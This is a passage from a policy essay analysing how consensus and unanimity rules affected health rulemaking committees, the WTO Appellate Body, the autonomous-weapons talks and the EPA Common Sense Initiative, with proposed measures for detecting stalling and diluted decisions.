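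The EPA could keep a question from a committee if its members were certain to disagree, but a permanent oversight body can't be so selective. The care-home board has to decide whether to close a dangerous home however divided its members are. A permanent body would therefore probably reach unanimity less often than the American committees did.

### Use since the 1990s

In 2000, Freeman and Langbein noted that only a few agencies negotiated rules, and that those agencies negotiated only a tiny minority of their rules. The Education Department still negotiates rules regularly. It ran four committees between June 2025 and May 2026, nearly as many as the whole federal government announced in an average year from 1983 to 1996. Congress required the department in 1992 to negotiate regulations on higher education, so this doesn't show that the department thinks negotiation is worth the trouble.

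The Education Department's recent committees offer no evidence that consensus saves time. The department took about five weeks less to publish its proposal after the talks on loan forgiveness failed than after the talks on student loans succeeded. The student-loan rule was much larger, so the comparison proves little, but failing to reach consensus plainly didn't delay the department.

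## How unanimous committees have performed in health administration

Congress sometimes orders an agency to negotiate a rule, so the agency can't reserve the procedure for easy subjects. In health administration, it has done this for two disputes that agencies had already failed to settle alone: which parts of the country are short of medical care, and how much Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, should pay for ambulances. The ambulance committee reached agreement in 2000. The shortage-area committee voted 21 to 2 for its report in 2011, but this fell short of consensus, which its members had defined as unanimity. The criteria it was set up to replace still appear to be in use.

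### The proposals of 1998 and 2008

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of the federal health department, labels places as "health professional shortage areas" and "medically underserved areas". According to the Negotiated Rulemaking Committee's *Final Report to the Secretary* (2011), at least 25 federal programmes use these labels to help direct billions of dollars. A shortage area can apply for clinicians from the National Health Service Corps. Doctors who practise there also receive a 10 per cent Medicare bonus if the label covers the whole area rather than one group of residents or one facility. An underserved area can apply for a federally funded community health centre.

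The criteria date from the 1970s. An area normally qualifies as a shortage area if it has at least 3,500 residents per primary care provider, or 3,000 if its needs are unusually high. The test for underserved areas combines the supply of doctors with infant mortality, poverty and the share of residents aged 65 or over. Its cut-off is the median county's score in 1975.

HRSA first tried to replace both tests with a single index of seven variables in 1998. The proposal drew more than 800 comments. Many people feared that clinics would lose their designations, and some saw a bias towards cities because the index included race, linguistic isolation and low birthweight. HRSA's second proposal, in 2008, would have kept about 90 per cent of existing designations. It drew over 700 comments, and the Negotiated Rulemaking Committee later recorded that critics this time saw a bias against cities. Jones,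 Ku and colleagues (2008), in *Designation of Medically Underserved and Health Professional Shortage Areas*, report that HRSA extended the comment period twice and then effectively withdrew the proposal on 23 July.

In the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Congress told the health department to negotiate instead.

### Fourteen months of talks

In a Federal Register notice (2010), HRSA planned for about 20 members and said that more than 25 would make effective negotiation extremely difficult. It later decided that such a technical subject, affecting many groups, needed a larger committee, and the health secretary appointed 28 members. HRSA had one seat. Some of the other members represented community health centres, rural clinics, hospitals or Native American health organisations, and others were researchers who knew how to measure access to care.

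The committee had 28 seats, but its membership still caused a dispute. The notice had listed the National Rural Health Association (NRHA) as a participant, but the association was left off and campaigned for a place. It urged its supporters to contact the head of HRSA and sent a message to Congress (NRHA, 2010). Its chief executive ended up on the committee.

HRSA expected about six meetings of two or three days each and wanted a final report by 1 July 2011. The committee needed 14 meetings, totaling 36 days. By February 2011, after roughly 100 hours of discussion, it had answered two of its 12 questions, according to NRHA. In April, members had much difficulty deciding how to weight the different measures of need, according to one member's notes on the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist (2011). He blamed this partly on the lack of a common language and partly on real disagreement.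 By July the committee was reviewing six possible models for geographic shortage areas alone. HRSA's representative, Edward Salsberg, opened the July meeting by saying that some places would lose designations and others would gain them, according to NRHA's *Health Profession Shortage Areas* (2011).

The ground rules described consensus as a decision that everyone present "can live with". At the last meeting, on 12 and 13 October, the members decided that neither an absence nor an abstention would block consensus. They then voted on each of the six designation methods and on the whole report.

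| Method for designating | For | Against | Abstaining | Not present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage areas | 21 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Population groups with a shortage | 21 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Facilities with a shortage | 18 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Underserved areas | 16 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Underserved populations | 18 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Exceptional underserved populations | 23 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Whole report** | **21** | **2** | **0** | **5** |

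The method for facilities won unanimous support with 18 votes, while the method for shortage areas failed with 21. Both results follow from the committee's unanimity rule, but 18 votes are only 64 per cent of its 28 seats. A supermajority rule would also have depended on how members counted absences. The whole report would have fallen one vote short of seven-ninths of all seats (22 votes), but would have easily passed a threshold of seven-ninths of the votes cast (18 votes).

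Members other than the two dissenters also had objections. Four voted against the list of clinicians to exclude when counting an area's providers, and five opposed the treatment of county jails. At least three of those five did not vote against the whole report, so some members evidently tolerated parts they disliked.

### Why two members refused

The two dissenters were Timothy McBride, a professor at Washington University in St Louis, and William Scanlon, a consultant at the National Health Policy Forum. Neither represented clinics or local governments with designations to protect. They explained their reasons in a minority report in the Negotiated Rulemaking Committee's *Appendices and Addenda* (2011).

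They complained mainly that the committee had run out of time and filled the gaps with its own judgement. Between the last two meetings, a test showed that the draft criteria for underserved populations could cover 93 per cent of the nation. Members changed the criteria at the final meeting, but nobody tested the new version. The report also proposed designating some places with 1,500 to 3,000 residents per provider as shortage areas, depending on where they fell on an exponential curve that took account of deaths and poverty. The full committee didn't see this formula until the last day. Members chose the weights in the underservice index by vote, and McBride and Scanlon asked why different members wouldn't have chosen different weights.

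They also thought the criteria would designate too many places. The committee's own estimates show how far eligibility would have spread:

| Residents, in millions | Shortage areas | Underserved areas |
|---|---|---|
| Currently designated | 33.4 | 71 |
| Likely to lose designation | 12 | 16 |
| Newly eligible | 20.5 | 48 |
| New total | 41.9 | 103 |

McBride and Scanlon expected this to hurt the neediest places. The National Health Service Corps had 9,039 vacancies in 2010, up from 5,022 in 2007, even though its workforce had nearly doubled. If more places competed for the same clinicians, a richer area with pockets of poverty could pay for a survey to support its application, while a uniformly poor area might struggle to put together an application from existing data.

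Sixteen members argued in a joint reply that a designation only lets a place apply for money, and that HRSA decides who gets it. HRSA had recently received more than 800 applications for new health centre sites, almost three times the number it expected to fund, and had scored all of them. The 16 also pointed out that their cut-off for underserved areas would cover a third of the population, compared with half under the original rule. McBride and Scanlon called that comparison specious because the supply of doctors had grown considerably since the 1970s.

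The majority's argument about applications is a good one for grants, but it doesn't apply to the Medicare bonus, which doctors in shortage areas receive automatically. Designating less needy areas therefore weakens doctors' incentive to work in needier ones. The committee had tried to keep total bonus payments roughly constant, but the dissenters replied that its estimate left out areas that would qualify once states submitted local data.

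The two sides also disagreed about whether to count clinicians whom federal programmes had placed in an area. If HRSA counts them, the area may lose its designation and then the clinicians, and so qualify again. Members called this the "yo-yo" effect, and the majority wanted to prevent it by not counting these clinicians. In tests, leaving out only half of them would have caused between 5 and 25 per cent of the affected health centres and rural clinics to lose their designations. That shows how much the counting rule matters to clinics, but not how often areas would lose and regain their designations. The 16 signatories included representatives of community health centres and rural clinics, who had an obvious interest in the answer, though they may still have been right. The signatories answered the demand for evidence by saying that an experiment would harm the communities it studied.

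The two who voted no were not the only ones frustrated with the process. John Supplitt of the American Hospital Association, whose alternate attended the final meeting, complained that members had reviewed the final report hastily by email. He said there had been no time to model the effects in each state, and he called the negotiation "unsatisfactory". He also asked for evidence for several thresholds that the majority had accepted.

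### What the lost unanimity changed

Under the ground rules, the health department would publish any consensus as its proposed rule unless the law prevented it, and members would support the rule during public comment. Without consensus, HRSA would write its own rule, taking into account whatever the committee had agreed on. The Incidental Economist's *Rulemaking Committee Recommends New HPSA/MUA Designation Methods 21-2*, by a member who voted yes, says that a unanimous text would have gone forward word for word, but that with two of the 23 votes against it, the text was only guidance. Unlike the Global Fund's board, which can vote when consensus fails, this committee had no fallback rule.

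McBride and Scanlon saw this as a reason to vote no. NRHA's *Rulemaking Committee Recommends New HPSA/MUA Designation Methodology* reports that both believed their votes would give the health secretary the flexibility to write the strongest possible rule. They wanted more analysis, not a concession for a group they represented, so they weren't hold-outs. They preferred the default, a rule that the department would finish later, to the one in front of them.

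No such rule appears to have followed. In a February 2026 notice, HRSA still cites the part of the federal regulations that contained the old shortage criteria in 2011. If no rule followed, the actual default was the 1970s criteria rather than the agency-written rule that members had discussed. The two dissenters may have given up an imperfect improvement and gained nothing in return.

Unanimity does not explain all of this. HRSA could have proposed the two methods that nobody opposed, as the committee urged, but it doesn't seem to have adopted those either. Even a unanimous report would have gone out for public comment. Only committee members had promised to support a consensus, so residents of areas about to lose a designation could still have objected, as they did in 1998 and 2008.

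HRSA still finds it hard to withdraw shortage designations under the existing criteria. In 2026 it decided not to withdraw those that its latest review had marked for removal, and gave state offices more time to update their data. These areas will stay "proposed for withdrawal" until HRSA re-evaluates them for the 2027 list (Rural Health Information Hub, 2026). By contrast, HRSA took only eight months to settle criteria for sending maternity clinicians to existing shortage areas. It asked for comments in September 2021 and finalised the criteria the following May (HRSA, 2026). Those criteria rank places that already have the designation, so no place could lose its designation because of them.

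The two no votes came from McBride and Scanlon, experts with full seats, so their doubts about the evidence had the same force as a veto from a group that the rule would harm. Majority voting with a separate veto, which Bouton and colleagues proposed, would have let the two experts vote no without stopping the report. Non-voting expert seats would have had a similar effect. Either arrangement might have produced a rule with the faults the experts had identified, so a board that makes its experts easy to outvote should at least have to answer their objections in writing.

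### The committee that agreed on ambulance fees

Medicare used to pay hospitals for ambulance journeys according to their costs, and independent operators according to what they charged. In 1997 Congress ordered a national fee schedule, to begin on 1 January 2000, and required the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which ran Medicare, to negotiate it. Earlier that year, HCFA had proposed tying payment to whether a patient needed basic or advanced life support. After receiving an extremely large number of comments, it left the question to the committee formed to negotiate the schedule.

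HCFA planned for about ten participants and no more than 15, according to *Medicare Program* (1999), its notice announcing the talks. It invited organisations of ambulance companies, air ambulances, hospitals, nursing homes, fire chiefs, fire fighters and volunteer fire services, along with the state officials in charge of emergency care. Two associations of emergency doctors had to share a seat. The list included no patient organisation. Firehouse's *New Ambulance Fee Schedule To Impact Some Fire Departments*, a trade-press article, reports that the committee had 11 members in the end, including HCFA.

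HCFA also decided in advance that members could not discuss total payments, the base year, the billing codes or which journeys Medicare covers. The law capped total payments in the first year at what Medicare would have paid under the old system. HCFA lowered that cap by $65 million, the saving it had expected from its abandoned proposal, which was about 4 per cent of Medicare's ambulance spending in 1997. Members could negotiate the relative price of each level of care, payments for mileage, adjustments for rural areas and how quickly to phase in the new fees.

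HCFA wanted the talks to finish by the end of June 1999. They didn't, and in August HCFA gave the committee until 15 February 2000. Members reached consensus on some definitions of service levels at the August meeting (HCFA 1999). The fire fighters' union, the IAFF, later told a Senate committee that industry representatives had voted in February 2000 to agree to the schedule.

The decision rule is less certain here than in the shortage-area case because HCFA expected the members to define consensus themselves. The outcome shows that competing ambulance providers could agree on a schedule with the agency that paid them, but it doesn't prove that every member had a veto and declined to use it.

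The agreement led to a rule, but more than two years after the date Congress had set. HCFA's *Medicare Program; Fee Schedule for Payment of Ambulance Services* (2000) proposed the negotiated schedule in September 2000, and the agency, by then renamed the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), issued the final version in February 2002, according to CMS (2002). HCFA had postponed the schedule while it prepared its computers for the year 2000, so part of the delay was unrelated to consensus.

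At least one participant, the IAFF, stood by the agreement afterwards. In its Senate testimony, it opposed any increase in the base fee beyond normal inflation and looked forward to the schedule "as negotiated". But *Rural Ambulances* (July 2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, concluded that the payments could be better targeted, even though the participants had agreed to them.

### What separated the two committees

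| | Shortage areas | Ambulance fees |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 28 | 11 |
| Definition of consensus | Unanimity of votes cast, ignoring abstentions | Every interest agrees, unless members chose otherwise |
| First deadline | 1 July 2011 | End of June 1999 |
| End of talks | October 2011 | February 2000 |
| Stated default | HRSA writes the rule | HCFA sets the fees |
| Total fixed in advance | No | Yes |
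| Result | 21 to 2, no new rule apparent | Agreement, final rule in 2002 |

The shortage-area committee's larger size is the most obvious difference, and it probably mattered because each extra member was another possible objector. Its subject was also harder to divide into separate interests. But 21 of the 23 people who voted agreed, including representatives of groups that had fought one another over the earlier proposals. The number of interests doesn't explain why the two objectors were researchers.

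Deadlines explain less than the dissenters' complaints might suggest. Both committees missed their first deadline. HCFA gave its committee more than seven extra months, and the shortage-area committee took about four. A few more months of testing might have satisfied McBride and Scanlon on the untested criteria. But they also disagreed with the majority about how many places to designate, and more data wouldn't necessarily have settled that.

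On paper, the two committees had almost the same default, since the agency would decide alone if members failed to agree. The ambulance operators had much better reason to believe that the agency would act. Congress had ordered HCFA to produce a schedule, and HCFA had already cut $65 million from the total before negotiations began. HRSA had withdrawn its last two attempts, so members who were content with the existing designations could reasonably expect them to stay in place if the committee failed. No member admitted to voting on that basis, and the two who voted no wanted HRSA to act, so this is more a weakness in the design than an explanation of the vote.

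The fixed total may be the most interesting difference, because it prevented members from using Medicare's money to buy agreement. A higher fee for rural journeys had to come out of someone else's payments. The shortage-area committee could win over nervous members by designating more places, and its proposal would have added 32 million people to the underserved areas. Adding places made a large majority easier to assemble, but it also gave the dissenters one of their two main objections. With a fixed budget, they might have had less to object to, but representatives of places that stood to lose might have objected instead.

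### The Swiss outpatient tariff

Switzerland gave doctors, hospitals and insurers joint control of a fee schedule for much longer than either American negotiation lasted. TARMED, introduced in 2004, assigned points to each outpatient medical service. The tariff rested on agreements between the national associations, so the old points stayed in force unless all of them consented to a revision.

This default favoured anyone whose services had become quicker or cheaper to provide since the associations set the points. A specialist paid for an hour's work that now took half an hour had little to gain from a revision, and the insurers didn't want to raise other fees without cutting the specialist's. The associations never agreed on a full overhaul of TARMED.

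Since 2013, Swiss law has allowed the Federal Council, the national government, to adjust an outdated tariff if the parties can't agree on a revision. It used this power in 2014, when it moved money from technical services to primary care, and again in 2018, mainly to reduce overpayment. This ended the freeze but didn't bring quick agreement, and TARMED wasn't replaced until January 2026. The new system combines a revised tariff called TARDOC with flat rates for some treatments. The associations maintain it through a company they own jointly, and the Federal Council has to approve the result.

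The Swiss government had to wait nine years for a general power to revise TARMED. The American agencies could act alone from the start, but HRSA's record shows that an agency with that power may not use it.

### How far three cases can go

All three disputes were about which providers or places would receive public money, and in each, somebody benefited from the old arrangement. They were already difficult before anyone asked for consensus. They therefore help balance the evidence from the environmental rules that Coglianese studied, where the agency could avoid the hardest subjects, but they were also unusually hard tests of unanimity.

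Three cases are too few to show how often unanimous health bodies succeed. They also can't separate the causes. The ambulance committee was smaller than the shortage-area committee, had a fixed total, and had a more believable default, and any one of these differences might have been enough. The Swiss associations governed a tariff year after year instead of writing one rule, so their long deadlock may be a poor guide to how a committee that meets once and disbands would perform.

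The strongest comparison is within the shortage-area case, where only the procedure changed. HRSA failed twice when it wrote the criteria itself and invited comments, and the reform failed again when 28 members had to agree unanimously. Majority voting would have produced a recommendation in October 2011, but HRSA would still have had to take designations away from areas with millions of residents.

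## Telling when a body is stalling or diluting its decisions

The shortage-area committee failed in plain view, with a recorded vote and a minority report. Other bodies keep meeting and may even announce agreements while their important decisions wait or lose their content. Someone outside the body can often detect this from its agendas, drafts and voting records:

1. List every decision that anyone has asked the body to make, with the date of the request. Include requests that never reached the agenda.
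2. For each open item, find out when a complete text first had majority support and what has happened since.
3. For each finished item, compare the first full draft with the final text.
4. Check how many of the finished items deal with the problems that members called most important at the start.
5. Ask members in private whether they support what they agreed to.

### How much of a delay comes from the decision rule

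Stalling means failing to decide, or deciding too late to matter. The simplest measure is the age of the oldest open item. Open items must include those a member has kept off the agenda, since otherwise a body could improve its result by refusing to discuss them.

Age alone doesn't reveal the cause. Suppose the care-home board takes 20 months to adopt a fire-safety rule. Its staff need nine months to write a full draft, and members spend four more commenting on it. By then seven of the nine members support the text, but the other two hold out for six months. Publication takes the last month. If seven votes had been enough, the board would have saved six months, and the other 14 would have passed anyway. (Six may be an underestimate, because staff who know that any member can block a draft may write it more slowly.)

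Once a text with majority support is waiting, the next thing to examine is what the objectors do with the time.

| Tactic | How it works | Visible sign | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the agenda | A member disputes the order of business or who may attend, so formal discussion can't start | The item moves from one meeting to the next | Share of scheduled formal time lost to procedure |
| Blocking appointments | Seats stay empty until the body lacks a quorum | Objections don't concern the candidates | Filled seats above the quorum, and days each seat has been vacant |
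| Repeatedly requesting studies | Each study postpones the vote | A new request follows every answer | Number of extensions, and share of studies tied to a specific decision |
| Linking unrelated demands | A member withholds agreement on one item to win another | The objector has no complaint about the text | Share of objections that concern something outside the item |

Requests for study are the hardest to judge, because a member with honest doubts may ask for the same study as one who is stalling. Before the study begins, the chair can ask the member who requested it to write down which results would lead her to vote yes. If she can't name any, the study won't settle her objection.

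A study also has to justify the delay it causes. Suppose six months of tests on fire doors have a one-in-five chance of preventing a mistake that would cost residents £1 million. The tests are then worth £200,000 on average, and the board should skip them if six months without a rule would cost residents more than that.

### The World Trade Organization's missing judges

A government that lost a trade dispute before a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) could appeal to the Appellate Body. The body had seven members who served four-year terms, and three of them heard each appeal. The WTO filled the seats by consensus, which means that no WTO member present formally objects.

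In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member of the Appellate Body, and from 2017 it blocked every attempt to fill a vacancy. By October 2018 only three members remained, which was the quorum for hearing an appeal. Their term end dates were known, so anyone comparing the number of filled seats with the quorum could see the danger 14 months ahead. Two of the three terms expired on 10 December 2019, and from the next day the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals.

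The United States complained that the judges exceeded their powers and missed their 90-day deadline for rulings, but it wasn't objecting to particular candidates. Its demand was a form of linkage, though it was related to the appointments, since a government can reasonably consider how a court behaves before it appoints more judges.

The American response to a proposed settlement looks more like stalling. A member who wants a decision changed can usually say what change would satisfy them. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that restated many of the limits the United States wanted the judges to respect. The United States rejected it and said members first had to understand why the judges had ignored the existing limits. The other governments therefore had no text they could sign to end the block.

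By early 2025, a group that had grown to 130 of the WTO's 166 members had proposed filling the vacant seats more than 80 times. A majority vote would have filled them, so the consensus rule caused the delay.

A single member can block appointments to the WTO's appeals court, and the default rule for adopting rulings made that block more damaging. The WTO adopts a panel's ruling unless every member objects, but it has to wait if either side has appealed. A losing government can therefore appeal to a court with no judges and keep the ruling from taking effect.

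### The autonomous weapons talks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. For more than a decade, governments have discussed how to regulate these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its conferences can adopt a declaration only if all 128 parties agree, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian's reporting.

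The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but had left open whether these would be legally binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, then asked the conference to start them.

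After talks that ran through the last night, the conference adopted a much weaker mandate. The table compares it with what UN Secretary-General António Guterres and many states had wanted, based on News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

| | What supporters wanted | What the conference adopted |
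|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate a treaty | "Elaborate" an instrument |
| Legal force | Binding | Left open, with experts to make a recommendation |
| Deadline | End of 2026 | Two more years |

Russia had obstructed the conference from its first day. It objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, which pushed the discussion into informal sessions. It later demanded changes to passages of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons. Both details come from *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, published by the news aggregator Head Topics, but diplomats quoted in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, also blamed Russian procedural objections for the cancellation of some formal sessions. Because of the disputes, the conference could not review how states were applying the convention's existing rules, which it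 should have done regardless of what it decided about new weapons.

Other states opposed binding rules. The United States was reluctant, and Antena 3 lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. But diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for wording everyone could accept. A state can oppose a decision without stalling it, and outsiders can use a record of procedural objections to help tell the difference.

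An overwhelming majority of the states at the conference wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, so a majority vote would probably have approved the mandate that week. It is less certain that this would have led to better control of the weapons, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Maggi and Morelli's argument for unanimity in bodies that can't enforce their decisions applies here.

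States can also take decisions outside a stalled forum. They banned cluster munitions through a separate process in 2008, and some observers now want the same for autonomous weapons. Antena 3 reports that the convention hasn't produced a new law regulating weapons in 30 years, although its members agreed in 2003 on rules for clearing explosives left after a war. The number of decisions members take elsewhere is a useful measure of stalling, since few would set up a new process if the old one worked, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

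### A delay with other causes

The European standards for artificial intelligence were also late, but consensus probably explains less of that delay. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two technical standards organisations, to write standards for the EU's AI Act by 30 April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The standards turn the act's duties, such as making high-risk AI systems accurate and open to human oversight, into requirements that engineers can check.

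These organisations define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any major interest on important points, and state that it need not mean unanimity. National standards bodies then approve the text by a weighted majority, so no single country can block the vote. A persistent objection can still slow the committee that writes the draft.

The work would probably have taken a long time under any decision rule. The Commission made its request more than a year before the act became law, so the experts started while legislators were still changing the text. Existing international standards dealt mostly with risks to the organisations that use AI, whereas the act protects people's health, safety and rights. So the experts had to write much of the material from scratch, usually alongside their regular jobs.

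In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed delayed standards to skip the separate final vote if they passed an earlier one, and assigned small groups of experts to finish some drafts. The use of small groups suggests that large committees were having trouble agreeing on wording. But for much of the delay there was no finished text to vote on, and changing the voting threshold wouldn't have produced one. To measure how much the consensus requirement slowed the work, an outsider would need to know how long each draft waited after most of its committee was ready to approve it.

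### Six ways consensus can weaken decisions

A body can avoid stalling by diluting its decisions, making them weaker, vaguer or less important. Coglianese identified six harms of consensus in *Is Consensus an Appropriate Basis for Regulatory Policy?*, an essay on environmental regulation. Some weaken decisions, and others raise the cost of making them. He also objected that consensus turns officials from accountable decision makers into facilitators or negotiating partners.

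Members choose topics they expect to agree on instead of more important ones. The care-home board might write a leaflet about choosing a home because it can't agree on how many staff a home needs.

Vague wording can be a sign that a body is diluting its decisions. Members settle on words that each side can read in its own way. For example, nursing home companies and residents can both accept "adequate staffing" as long as nobody says how many nurses that means.

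When every member must agree, decisions can sink to the lowest common denominator, because they can be no stronger than the least willing member will accept. Even a precise rule can be weak in this way, such as one that requires only one nurse for every 60 residents.

Satisfying every member takes more meetings, which add time and expense. The poorest groups find these hardest to afford, as they did in the EPA's negotiated rulemakings.

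Members who have worked hard for an agreement may unrealistically expect it to survive intact, even if another authority can change it. They may also expect far more ambitious results than a body with so many vetoes can deliver.

Deciding by consensus can create new conflicts among members over who has a seat, what consensus means, or what exactly they agreed to. These disputes would not arise if an official made the decision.

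| Harm | Visible sign | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tractable topics | Manuals and pilot projects multiply | Share of finished items that address the problems members ranked highest at the start |
| Imprecision | "Regularly" or "appropriate" replaces a date or number | Measurable duties lost between drafts |
| Lowest common denominator | The final text describes what the least willing member already does | Share of regulated organisations that would have to change anything |
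| Time and cost | Smaller groups stop attending | Staff days per decision for each group |
| Unrealistic expectations | Members announce as final what others can still change | Agreed provisions that a later authority alters |
| New conflicts | Members argue about seats and ground rules | Share of meeting time spent on procedure |

Consensus doesn't always lead to weak results. Susskind argues in *Building Consensus* that many negotiated outcomes require regulated companies to accept constraints. But he is defending groups whose advice an agency can ignore. A company in such a group may accept a constraint because it fears the agency will otherwise impose a stricter one, so these cases are weaker evidence about a body whose failure to agree leaves the company free to carry on.

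### The Common Sense Initiative

In 1994 the EPA set out to find "cleaner, cheaper, and smarter" ways of protecting the environment. It wanted to look at each industry as a whole instead of regulating air, water and waste separately. The agency chose six industries: car manufacturing, computers and electronics, iron and steel, metal finishing, petroleum refining and printing. Each had a subcommittee with members from companies, government, environmental and community groups, and unions. A council considered the subcommittees' ideas and made recommendations to the head of the EPA. The council and subcommittees all worked by consensus.

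The council defined consensus as a position that every member could accept or support, even if it wasn't their first choice. Some members treated this as a veto. One person could halt a group's work where ground rules and facilitation were weak, according to *Analysis and Evaluation of the EPA Common Sense Initiative* (Kerr, Greiner, Andersen and April, 1999), an independent evaluation funded by the EPA. The petroleum subcommittee spent much of its first two years discussing ground rules, and the car subcommittee never settled on any.

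At Congress's request, its audit agency, GAO, reviewed the initiative's progress in *Regulatory Reinvention* (1997). GAO found that in almost three years the initiative had produced three formal recommendations, none of which proposed the kind of change the EPA had expected. Of the 15 current projects GAO reviewed, 11 had no provision for measuring results. The EPA mainly tracked activities such as meetings, but the number of meetings a body holds doesn't show whether it is making decisions.

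Work sped up after that. The subcommittees adopted deadlines, members got to know one another's concerns, and the EPA took a stronger lead. The car subcommittee developed and completed most of its projects in its last nine months. By the time the initiative ended in December 1998, its groups had worked on more than 40 projects and sent the agency nearly 30 recommendations.

Only four projects led to recommended changes in regulations, all on very narrow points. One would let metal finishers store a hazardous sludge for 180 days instead of 90 if they recycled it. Another changed how steelmakers monitor pressure in electric furnaces. Kerr, Greiner, Andersen and April report that participants gradually stopped expecting the initiative to bring far-reaching change to the EPA's rules and lowered their goals.

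Coglianese and Allen (2003), in *Building Sector-Based Consensus*, reviewed projects in all six industries and judged their achievements modest at best. They partly blamed the consensus rule. Faced with delays, participants turned to work they could agree on, such as training manuals or case studies, and left the more significant issues alone. This avoided conflict but gave up larger economic and environmental improvements.

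Before 1997, the iron and steel subcommittee had finished or begun to carry out 12 of its 16 projects, which made it look successful. But when it reviewed its work in autumn 1996, it found that members didn't think they were addressing the industry's larger issues. They spent the next two years trying to agree on broader goals, but the discussion became polarised and they failed. The subcommittee had stopped avoiding its disagreements, but a count of finished projects would suggest that it had got worse.

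Kerr, Greiner, Andersen and April give consensus more credit, attributing some of the most creative results to it, especially a national programme for metal finishers. The subcommittee's new environmental, community and union members had threatened to walk out because they thought regulators and companies had rigged the agenda. Clear ground rules persuaded them to stay, and they strengthened the programme's commitments on preventing pollution and protecting workers. Participating plants aimed to cut organic toxic emissions by 90 per cent from 1992 levels by 2002. More than 150 had signed up by the end of 1998.

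That is a much more ambitious outcome than a training manual, but it was voluntary and at that point consisted of promises. Metal finishers had also been working with regulators since 1990, so their subcommittee started with an advantage. The evaluation relied mainly on more than 100 interviews with participants, EPA staff and facilitators, who may have overvalued something they had spent years building. The EPA praised the initiative for unprecedented cooperation among the affected groups, but that cooperation does not show that the air became cleaner.

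The subcommittees' other problems make it hard to say how much harm the consensus rule did. Weak facilitation, missing deadlines and a lack of technical help for non-industry members would also have slowed a body that voted by majority. The rule probably had its clearest effect on the choice of projects, because members could expect any one opponent to block a more ambitious plan.

### Agreement without persuasion

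Members sometimes reach false agreement, in which they stop objecting to a decision without being persuaded that it is right. They may be tired, or they may fear the default, as the legal-aid negotiator on AHEAD did. Unanimity puts particular pressure on the last objector, because everyone can see who is holding up the decision.

A broad definition of consensus can make false agreement harder to detect. In October 1997 the EPA issued a paper to clarify the term for the Common Sense Initiative. A member could fully support a proposal, accept it as less than her first choice, let it go forward without dissent, or let it go forward while recording a different view. Only the fifth option, indicating no consensus, would stop it. The announcement would therefore be the same whether nine members fully supported a proposal or merely let it go forward. A body can keep this rule and still inform outsiders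 by publishing how many members chose each response.

Changes in membership can also create an appearance of agreement. The EPA removed or declined to reinvite environmental or environmental-justice representatives on three of the initiative's subcommittees, without clear criteria for what counted as irresponsible participation. It may have had good reasons, but a consensus reached after an objector leaves doesn't mean the remaining members answered the objection.

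An outsider can trace what happened to each recorded objection. The body may have changed the text, produced new evidence or given the objector something she wanted elsewhere. If an objection disappears and the record shows none of these, the member may have given up. The share of objections that disappear this way is a rough measure of false agreement, though it misses anything members settled in private.

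An anonymous survey after the decision can catch some of those cases. It should ask separately whether the text is better than the default and whether it is a good decision. Suppose all nine members of the care-home board approve a staffing rule. In the survey, all nine say it is better than having no rule, but only five call it good. The other four agreed because they feared having no rule. The decision would still be legitimate, but the board shouldn't claim that every member thinks it is good.

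### Dilution or fair compromise

Every negotiated text differs from its first draft, so one weakened provision isn't enough to prove dilution. The table shows two possible outcomes for the care-home board's proposal on staffing figures.

| First draft | Compromise | Diluted text |
|---|---|---|
| Publish figures every month | Publish every three months | Publish "regularly" |
| Include nights and weekends | Unchanged | Include them "where practicable" |
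| An outside auditor checks the figures yearly | Inspectors make two unannounced visits a year | Homes review their own figures |
| £5,000 fine for a missing report | Fine after one warning | No fine |
| **Four measurable duties or penalties** | **Four** | **None** |

A provision counts as measurable if an outsider could tell whether someone had broken or applied it. Counting these provisions is easy and the result is hard to dispute, but the count gives trivial and vital duties equal weight. It can also mislead if the residents put extra demands in the first draft to trade away. The final text might then have half as many duties as the first draft but keep everything the residents cared about.

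An outsider should ask what justified the change to each provision that became weaker. The justification may be evidence that the original provision was unnecessary or wouldn't work, or an exchange in which the members who gave it up gained something they valued. The final text must also still serve the purpose that the body set before the talks began, and require somebody to act differently than they would have under the default. A text that meets these conditions is a fair compromise even if nobody likes all of it. If provisions became weaker only because a member threatened to block the text, the body has diluted it.

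The Common Sense Initiative's agreement on recycling cathode ray tubes, the glass screens in old televisions and monitors, passes this test. Industry wanted the leaded glass exempt from hazardous-waste rules because the rules made it too expensive to handle and transport for recycling. Environmental groups and state officials supported the idea of recycling but worried that someone might dump the glass as dust or turn it into food containers. The subcommittee recommended exempting companies from the hazardous-waste requirements if they followed specific handling standards. These included moving the tubes whole instead of crushed, which cost more because whole tubes take up more space. The agreement gave industry a workable way to recycle the glass while protecting against the dangers the other members had named.

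The autonomous weapons mandate does much worse. Supporters gave up a commitment to negotiate binding rules, and the record contains no evidence that such rules were unnecessary. They did get a two-year schedule, and the UN's disarmament chief stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. But the mandate doesn't require any state to restrict any weapon, and the experts must again draw up their instrument by consensus.

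## Adding a way out of deadlock

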